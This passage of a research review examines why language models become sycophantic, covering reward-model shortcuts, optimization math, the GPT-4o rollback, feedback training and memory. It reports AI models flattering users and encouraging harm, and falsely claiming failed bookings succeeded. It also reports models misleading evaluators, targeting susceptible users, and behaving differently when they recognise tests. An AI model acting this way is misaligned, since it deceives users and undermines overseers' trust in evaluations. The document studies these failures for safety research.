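One possible cause is that features such as length and completeness overlap, so many different scores fit the same labels. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call reliance on the easier feature a shortcut. Their method, PRISM, uses the same labels but changes how the reward model is trained. It requires a larger score gap between the preferred answer and the other when the two are alike in length and tone, because shortcuts can't tell them apart. It also penalizes any correlation between scores and the shortcut features across a batch of answers. They report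 that PRISM improves accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and reduces reliance on shortcuts in language models tuned with the reward model.

An earlier method, InfoRM, makes the reward model compress its internal representation of an answer and keep only what helps to predict the preference. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that this does not force the model to drop length, which does help to predict the preference in most datasets. They instead train a second network to guess the unwanted feature from the reward model's activations, and train the reward model to make that guess fail. Unlike a simple correlation penalty, this can also catch nonlinear relationships.

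PRISM and this last method both require the developer to name the shortcut in advance. That is reasonable for length, which a program can count. For agreement, the developer would need a label for unjustified agreement. Penalizing all agreement would make the reward model less likely to favor responses that agree with users who are right, as deleting the agreement direction did.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

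When several ways of scoring answers fit the labels equally well, the one a reward model learns may depend on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score it gave every word in its vocabulary. Models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The probabilities that pretrained Gemma and Llama gave these words already differed in the same way.

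To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. In an additional test, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

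This suggests another explanation for the length result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models favoured longer rewrites although the Skywork labels apparently did not. Two of the four models trained on about 80,000 pairs, which may be too few to erase biases inherited from the base model. The other two had also trained on a mixture of about 632,000 pairs, but with a method meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Gemma and Llama versions of that kind of reward model too. Part of the excess that looks like compression could therefore be a pretraining prior that reaches the assistant through both the reward model and the assistant's own base model. However, Christian and colleagues tested single words about values, not length or agreement.

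Three of the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* share a training pipeline but have different base models. The rate at which they accepted wrong suggestions was 24% for the one built on Qwen3 8B, 31% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 43% for the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The base model seems to affect agreement, but the comparison is rough because each reward model was tested only on questions it could already answer, so the three sets of questions were somewhat different.

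## What stronger optimization does to agreement and length

Reward models score the agreeing answer higher on some prompts and the correction higher on others, so training harder against them does not necessarily make an assistant more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines whether sycophancy rises or falls when training optimizes its objective perfectly. Real training runs are imperfect, and they have increased sycophancy on some tests and reduced it on others.

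### When agreement rises

Take a single prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a weight, $w = \exp(r/\beta)$, and divides by $Z$, the average weight. The new rate of agreement is therefore the average of $A \cdot w$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old rate gives

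$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A,\,w)}{Z}$$

where the subscript "ref" marks averages over the reference model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights. Since $Z$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance settles whether agreement rises or falls. Nothing here is special to agreement. With length in place of $A$, the formula says that answers lengthen if the longer ones tend to carry larger weights, though it leaves out any growth that comes from the training objective rather than the reward.

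For a feature that is either present or absent, the change becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $p$ is how often the reference model agrees, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward, $w$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is roughly

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

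with $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ the average rewards of the two groups. Under weak pressure, then, agreement rises when agreeing answers score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues extend this to many prompts at once: if the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across the prompts, overall agreement rises at every $\beta$ above some threshold.

Below the threshold, a higher average score for agreeing answers does not guarantee that agreement will rise, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5). A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 31% of the time afterward at $\beta = 5$, but only 7% at $\beta = 1$, because the few high-scoring corrections then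 get most of the weight.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. A reward model picks the highest-scoring of $N$ answers without further training the language model, so $N$ determines how strong the optimization is. If $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, agreement changes by $N$ times the covariance between $A$ and $U^{N-1}$. This result is exact if no scores tie, whereas the reinforcement learning result assumes a perfect optimizer.

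### From a 56% preference to an 83% habit

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction 56% of the time, which is about the size of the largest single-feature effect in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A reward model that learns this accurately gives agreement a lead of

$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44}\approx 0.24$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by $\exp(0.24/0.1)$, or about 11. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the odds rise from 0.43 to about 4.8, so the tuned model agrees 83% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the same preference would raise agreement only to 35%. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement at $\beta = 0.1$ would have fallen to about 4%.

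The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, and that training reaches the ideal solution. It also assumes that the 56% applies to false beliefs in particular, which the helpfulness data do not show.

Shapira and colleagues remark that a model confident in its own knowledge leaves almost nothing to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, but this holds only under moderate optimization pressure. At $\beta = 0.04$, the setting in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the same 0.24 lead would raise an agreement rate of 1% to about 81%.

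### Tracing the gap back to the labels

The same log-odds calculation works when preferences vary from pair to pair. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create a gap between the two groups, and Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\bar r_1-\bar r_0=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correction wins})}$$

taken over such mixed pairs. The conditions are strict. The Bradley-Terry model must describe the raters' choices exactly, and the reward model must have unlimited data and be free to assign any score.

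This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Imagine that nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons overall, but the fawning answers lower the average log-odds to about −0.09. Under very weak optimization pressure, agreement would fall. Once $\beta$ drops below roughly 10, agreement rises because training shifts probability from the fawning answers to the milder agreeing ones. Since developers often use a $\beta$ well below 1, the average gap may be a poor guide in cases like this one.

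A reward model that fits the choices imperfectly weakens the link further. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, the theorem lowers the guaranteed gap by the average fitting error divided by 0.09. With the 0.24 lead in the worked example, an average error of just over two percentage points would reduce the guaranteed gap to zero. In one constructed case with four possible answers, the labels favour agreement by 0.32 on this measure, but the best-fitting reward model still scores corrections 0.07 higher.

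Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, but their main derivation can't support this because it assumes a reward model without such failures. If a real reward model scores agreement higher than its labels warrant, the covariance formula implies that optimization will amplify the excess too. The formula therefore can't be used to distinguish annotator bias from reward-model compression.

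They also conjecture that the labels are biased because raters who share a user's misconception tend to pick the answer that repeats it. If so, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages and strongly prefer agreement, which fits the conjecture but does not prove it.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

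To test how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included a user's mistaken hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a model told to support the user and 64 from the same model told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

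So these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. The two instructions also changed the style of the answers, and the team did not control for length or warmth, so part of each gap may come from style rather than agreement.

They next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Llama 3. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. Some success was to be expected, because the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting. But the test also shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions can predict whether agreement will rise or fall when another model answers without those instructions.

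A PPO-tuned version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the SFT version across all the prompts. This is harder to explain, because if corrections score higher on most prompts, we might expect sycophancy to fall overall. However, a few prompts where sycophantic answers score much higher can outweigh many where corrections score slightly higher. The PPO stage may also have used a reward that favored different answers. In addition, a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that raises the reward on some prompts can spread to others where it doesn't. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

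### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy as they optimized against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Feedback sycophancy means giving more positive feedback on an argument when the user claims to like it and more negative feedback when the user claims to dislike it. Answer sycophancy is a change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer. Mimicry means analysing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name, even though the model can identify the real poet.

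The best-of-N experiment used up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Selecting from more answers reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In a second reinforcement learning run, with an older 52-billion-parameter model and its own reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend.

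Mimicry therefore fell under best-of-N and rose under reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The starting models differed, which could be the whole explanation. But best-of-N also chooses among answers to the test prompt itself, so it directly shows what the reward model prefers there. Reinforcement learning trains on other prompts, so its effect on poems depends on what the model generalizes from them. Even if the reward model prefers answers that name the right poet, training with it on thousands of unrelated conversations could produce an assistant that accepts a user's wrong attribution.

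The covariance formula is consistent with either a rise or a fall in sycophancy, so neither is evidence against it unless someone measures the covariance first. The runs are evidence against the simpler idea that more optimization always increases sycophancy. Even within one run, the three kinds of sycophancy did not all move together. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and SFT contributed.

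They also compared the original reward model with a version that saw a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than best-of-N with the original. Optimization against the ordinary reward model could thus reduce sycophancy relative to the starting model and still leave more of it than a better reward would have. Whether RLHF causes sycophancy here therefore depends on whether the result is compared with the starting model or with what a better reward would have produced.

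On misconceptions that crowdworkers had judged, the Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive endorsement of the mistake to a bare correction 95% of the time. That result doesn't separate agreement from length and detail, because the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. Researchers then told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers per misconception and used the reward model to select one. Selection made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% with an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

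### Changing what the judge rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward and then retrained, which none of those runs did. They used language-model judges in place of a reward model trained on human choices. From a catalogue of about 3,600 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a scoring rubric for each. The prompt it was given did not mention sycophancy, but some rubrics still defined the value in terms of agreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

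Each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite. The team used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each of the 40 rubrics and on a neutral one, for 1,000 steps each, with prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They then gave every model about 3,300 test messages containing claims that warranted some challenge and counted how often it agreed inappropriately.

| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement under the emphasized rubrics (percentage points) |
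|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

At the end, the average rate was 39.88% with the emphasized rubrics, 36.93% with their opposites, and 37.89% with the neutral judge. About two thirds of the gap between the emphasized and opposite rubrics was above the neutral rate. The rate was higher with the emphasized rubric in all 20 pairs, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

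This experiment changed the reward while keeping the starting model, prompts and algorithm fixed, so it provides better causal evidence than a comparison of finished assistants. The growth of the gap over time is slightly less informative than it looks, because all the runs began from the same model and any real effect has to start near zero and widen. The continued widening at step 1,000 is more informative.

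The rise was also small. Rubrics chosen because they favoured agreement raised it by only two points over the neutral judge, whereas a slight preference produced a 53-point rise in the worked example. A thousand training steps on a small model may stop far short of the ideal solution, and a rubric that favours agreement in one conversation may favour correction in the next.

The search for suitable values also excluded those whose rubrics discourage agreement, so the average doesn't show how often an ordinary rubric has this effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. This is expected under the covariance account, because optimization strengthens whatever the judge rewards, and a kind-sounding value may or may not include agreement. The experiment also shows that a reward can add sycophancy even when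 no one collects human preference labels for it, although the judge and the rubric writer had presumably learned from human ratings.

### Penalizing agreement

If a gap in reward drives the increase, subtracting that gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that does so. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

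from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the worked example $\lambda$ comes to 0.24, exactly the lead that the labels had given to agreement. Agreement then stays at 30%. Of all the models that agree no more than the reference model did, the resulting one is closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. A separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would be expensive, so they also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

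The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce existing sycophancy. It also needs a program that can recognize both agreement and false beliefs, and training would exploit that program's mistakes. Penalizing only agreement with false beliefs spares justified agreement in theory, but a developer who could reliably identify false beliefs would have solved much of the problem by other means. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

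### Penalizing length

Lamparth and colleagues did train with a penalty, on length, and looked at what else changed. Their reward was

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and ran GRPO for 600 steps on Llama 3.2 3B. At the highest setting, ten extra tokens cost an answer 0.8 points.

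The penalty made answers shorter, more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. The model's stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, falling from 0.72 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How often the model flipped its answers in sycophancy tests did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence. Confidence and trivia accuracy held steady in the runs without a length penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that the pressure moved. Hedges and second thoughts take up tokens, so a per-token penalty encourages the model to drop them even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. The unpenalized runs suggest that the reward model was not pushing confidence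 up much by itself. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success.

Length is also linked to sycophancy. The team analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, presumably because telling someone they were wrong takes more explaining. In a separate test where the models gave only a verdict, there was no reliable link with length.

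At roughly four characters per token, 124.5 characters is about 31 tokens, so the strongest penalty would give the reply that sides with the author an advantage of about 2.5 points. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy. The sycophancy tests in the GRPO runs showed no such effect, but they measured whether models changed their answers. Nobody has yet trained models with the penalty and then tested them on disputes like these.

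### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a stored set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check cannot, in general, distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature. It also cannot reliably detect overcorrection.

Suppose two developers use the same corrected reward model to train different assistants. The first assistant rarely sounds overconfident, so there is little overconfidence for training to select. The second often does, and once length no longer raises the score, sounding confident becomes its easiest way to score highly. Both developers have the same stored answers and scores, so neither can tell from any statistic computed from them which assistant will go wrong, even if they also know the true quality of every stored answer. The formal proof builds four such cases, which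 differ only in the starting model and end in four different outcomes.

Under the theorem, a fixed test can miss a relocated bias, but relocation need not be common. The theorem also concerns test answers from a source other than the starting model, as in standard benchmarks. With enough answers from the starting model, the covariance formula gives the change in any measured feature for an ideal optimizer. Real optimizers are not ideal, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend training briefly, or running best-of-N, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, with at least two different starting models. They prove that answers from before and after the correction, together with their true quality and every relevant feature, are enough to distinguish the outcomes, though true quality is hard to measure in open-ended chat.

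An earlier correction for length, applied to the scores of five reward models, cut the average correlation between reward and length across AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models then favoured short answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-N depends on this within-prompt correlation because it compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, its accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 3.6 points in one case. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it.

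Debiasing experiments are limited in what they can show about causes. A penalty on length shortens answers whether or not the original reward favoured long ones, just as a penalty on agreement reduces agreement whatever caused it. So if answers get shorter once length is taken out of the reward, that does not prove the reward made them long. To show that it did, an experimenter would have to remove only the reward's preference for length, then confirm on the trained model's own answers that the change did exactly that.

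A failed correction, such as the length-balanced RLCD data, is just as ambiguous. Answers may stay long because length was never the cause, or because something correlated with length took its place. BA-DPO's partial success supports some role for annotators' preference for longer answers, but removing half of the growth doesn't show that this preference caused half of it.

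## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that changed several parts of its training at once. The updated model was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. It would flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week.

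OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* just after the rollback and a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. Neither post gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become.

### What changed and what the tests missed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model's behavior was a problem. That night it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

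OpenAI builds such an update by running SFT and then reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The rewards reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the final model. Developers often test small adjustments separately and then combine them. The April update combined adjustments for user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One of these adjustments added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

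OpenAI's posts leave it a little unclear how new the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was. OpenAI described such data in the first post as part of how it normally teaches its models, but called the reward an addition in the second.

Before launch, the model generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on stored sets of prompts. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update because users had responded well.

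The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. A good result therefore couldn't show whether the answers had improved or had only become more flattering.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured user reactions and the model's performance on offline tests, but it inferred the cause and called its account an "early assessment". It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

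A made-up example shows how reweighting could do this. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback 20%, the correction leads by

$$0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$$

With equal weights, the agreeing answer scores 0.10 higher. Neither reward has changed, and users like agreement no more than before, but according to the covariance account, training would now tend to increase agreement.

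The main reward could also lose influence to a signal that does not depend on whether the response agrees with the user. If that signal took half the weight, the correction's lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.15, and training would still favour correcting the user, but less strongly. Any rise in sycophancy would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the base model or the SFT data. OpenAI's remark about keeping sycophancy in check implies that something was already pushing towards agreement, but the company did not identify it.

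The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, but it removed every change at once. Separating the effects of even the three named changes would take eight models, one for each combination. OpenAI had tested adjustments separately, and they had looked beneficial, but those tests did not track sycophancy and could not reveal effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, a model's memory of a user's opinions might be harmless until training also rewards the model for pleasing that user, in which case the two changes would be jointly responsible.

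I therefore think the incident is weak evidence for annotator bias. Thumbs-up clicks resemble Chatbot Arena votes, which do favour agreement. But OpenAI published no breakdown showing that agreeable answers earned more of them, so the link between the clicks and the sycophancy is still OpenAI's best guess.

### Training on simulated users

An experiment from five months earlier had isolated the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and tuned it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so suits this feedback better than DPO, which needs pairs of answers. In each round, they had the model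 talk to the simulated users, then trained it on the conversations with the best and worst feedback.

The team built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn good feedback. In the first, users said they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, users asked for a booking through a tool whose failure they could not see. In the third, users were wondering whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

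Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. The starting model was already quite sycophantic in the political setting, and training made it more so. In the other settings, training produced behaviour that the starting model mostly avoided.

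All of these users rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. The susceptible users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. The result also held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

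Feedback from the sensible 98% did not override feedback from the others because a model can answer different prompts differently. The 98%'s feedback discouraged harmful answers mainly to people who sounded like them.

An average can easily hide this kind of harm. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model mistreated all of them and nobody else, the rate across all users would be only 2%. Two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a toxicity test often showed no change even when training had used only susceptible users. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the differences from the starting model disappeared.

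Safeguards helped only partly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling. Harmful behaviour also increased when the team trained Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

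The experiment shows that biased feedback is enough to produce severe sycophancy, even without a separate reward model to distort that feedback. It can't show how many real users give such feedback, because the team wrote the bias into the simulation. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

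Unlike the simulated model, GPT-4o was trained on several rewards, of which clicks were only one. Its sycophancy was also obvious within days, whereas the simulated model showed its worst behaviour only to a few users.

Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. A deployed assistant with memory can use what it has stored about a user to do this.

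### Memory and user profiles

OpenAI named memory as a possible contributor based on only scattered cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested the idea on 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the test set from their rubric experiment, in which each message comes from one of 953 invented characters. The models saw every message on its own and then preceded by a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. The table shows how the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with the message alone.

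| Material before the message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same character | +6.97 |
| Same profile, then a long conversation with that character | +3.53 |
| Same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a character, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different character | little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

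The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without GPT-4o Mini, the average increase would still be close to 6 points. The effect was much weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, perhaps because the profile was further away, or because a personal conversation had already supplied much of the same information.

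The models agreed more when given a conversation, even one from a different character, so they were not responding only to facts about the user. A personal exchange may set a friendlier tone that carries over to the next reply. But a stranger's profile had little effect, which suggests that personal details alone do not set that tone.

Some of the profile's effect may be more justified than it looks. The researchers labelled each claim before testing and used the same label in every condition. If a user overrates their ability and the profile mentions relevant experience, the claim becomes slightly more believable, but the grader still counts agreement as a fault. Agreement with a plainly false factual claim remains unjustified.

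Each model had the same weights in every condition, and only the text before the message differed. An assistant can therefore become more sycophantic after its developer switches on a memory feature, even with no new labels, reward model or optimization. The four explanations are still needed, because the models must have learned to agree more when given a user profile. The effect varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

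The results make OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to the GPT-4o incident more plausible, but they do not establish how much it contributed. The experiment placed synthetic profiles directly before the message, whereas real memories may be sparse or irrelevant. OpenAI's update also included work to incorporate memory better, which may have changed how the model used stored memories, and the experiment did not test that.

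### Current models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

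Sixteen months later, the safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had headings for hallucinations, mental-health conversations and deceptive interactions with users. None of those headings mentions sycophancy, though one of the sections could include a related measurement.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, except for what it calls "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests the opposite fault. The comparison does not show how often users can expect sycophantic answers.

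Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 sessions, often by playing a user, and a judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the chosen scenarios. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to lie, if it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. A model that yields to a developer's instructions in this way may not yield to a user's opinions.

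Anthropic says that its post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how the model should behave. It also says that crowdworkers still help improve its models by choosing the answers they prefer. Successive Claude models differ in many ways at once, so the improvement in Sonnet 5 is as hard to attribute to one change as the deterioration in GPT-4o was.

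Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema cites Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model may be less willing to correct a real user than a simulated one.

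## Whether models yield to users before any tuning

OpenAI did not identify what pushed the model towards agreement in the GPT-4o incident, and pretraining is one possible cause. Researchers have tested base models for sycophancy since 2022, and the first three tests gave conflicting results.

### Three early tests

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each prompt, a user gave a short biography that included an opinion, then asked a question about that opinion with two possible answers. In one prompt, a language researcher called Alice rejects the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, and the model has to say whether it agrees with the claim. Larger models sided with the user far more often than smaller ones. Models without any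 RLHF sided with the user about as often as models trained with it, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Perez and colleagues thought the behavior might come from pretraining text, since sites such as Reddit contain many conversations between people who share a view.

Their finding about RLHF covers only this kind of agreement. Sharma and colleagues used the same 52-billion-parameter model in their second reinforcement learning run, during which feedback sycophancy and answer sycophancy both rose.

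In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on Perez and colleagues' questions about language research, philosophy and politics. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the models did not favor the answers that matched it. When the prompt included the opinion, agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion- to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest model's agreement by 26.0%. The tuned models also accepted false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user, introduced as a mathematics professor, agreed with the sums. Without the user's opinion, all but the smallest model rejected such sums nearly every time.

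This tuning used no preference labels and no reward model, so neither annotator bias nor reward-model compression can explain the increase. Wei and colleagues suspect that the tuning data did not teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. When they tuned the models further on claims whose truth did not depend on the user's opinion, agreement fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model.

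In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist found the Anthropic result odd because a base model has no evidence that the "Assistant" in the transcript shares Alice's opinion. On the questions about language research, a model that ignored the user would give the user's answer an average probability of 50%. OpenAI's base model davinci gave it 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did side with users.

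Readers of the post suggested several explanations for the mismatch. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the user's answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Both statistics gave similar results. Restoring the original ending of the prompt raised davinci's figure only to 56.7% and slightly lowered davinci-002's. One reader suspected that Anthropic's models without RLHF had already been trained on sample assistant conversations, but Perez had said they hadn't. Size doesn't explain the mismatch either, since davinci has 175 billion parameters. The most likely remaining explanation is a difference in pretraining data, which neither company has published.

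### The lead, the push and the flip

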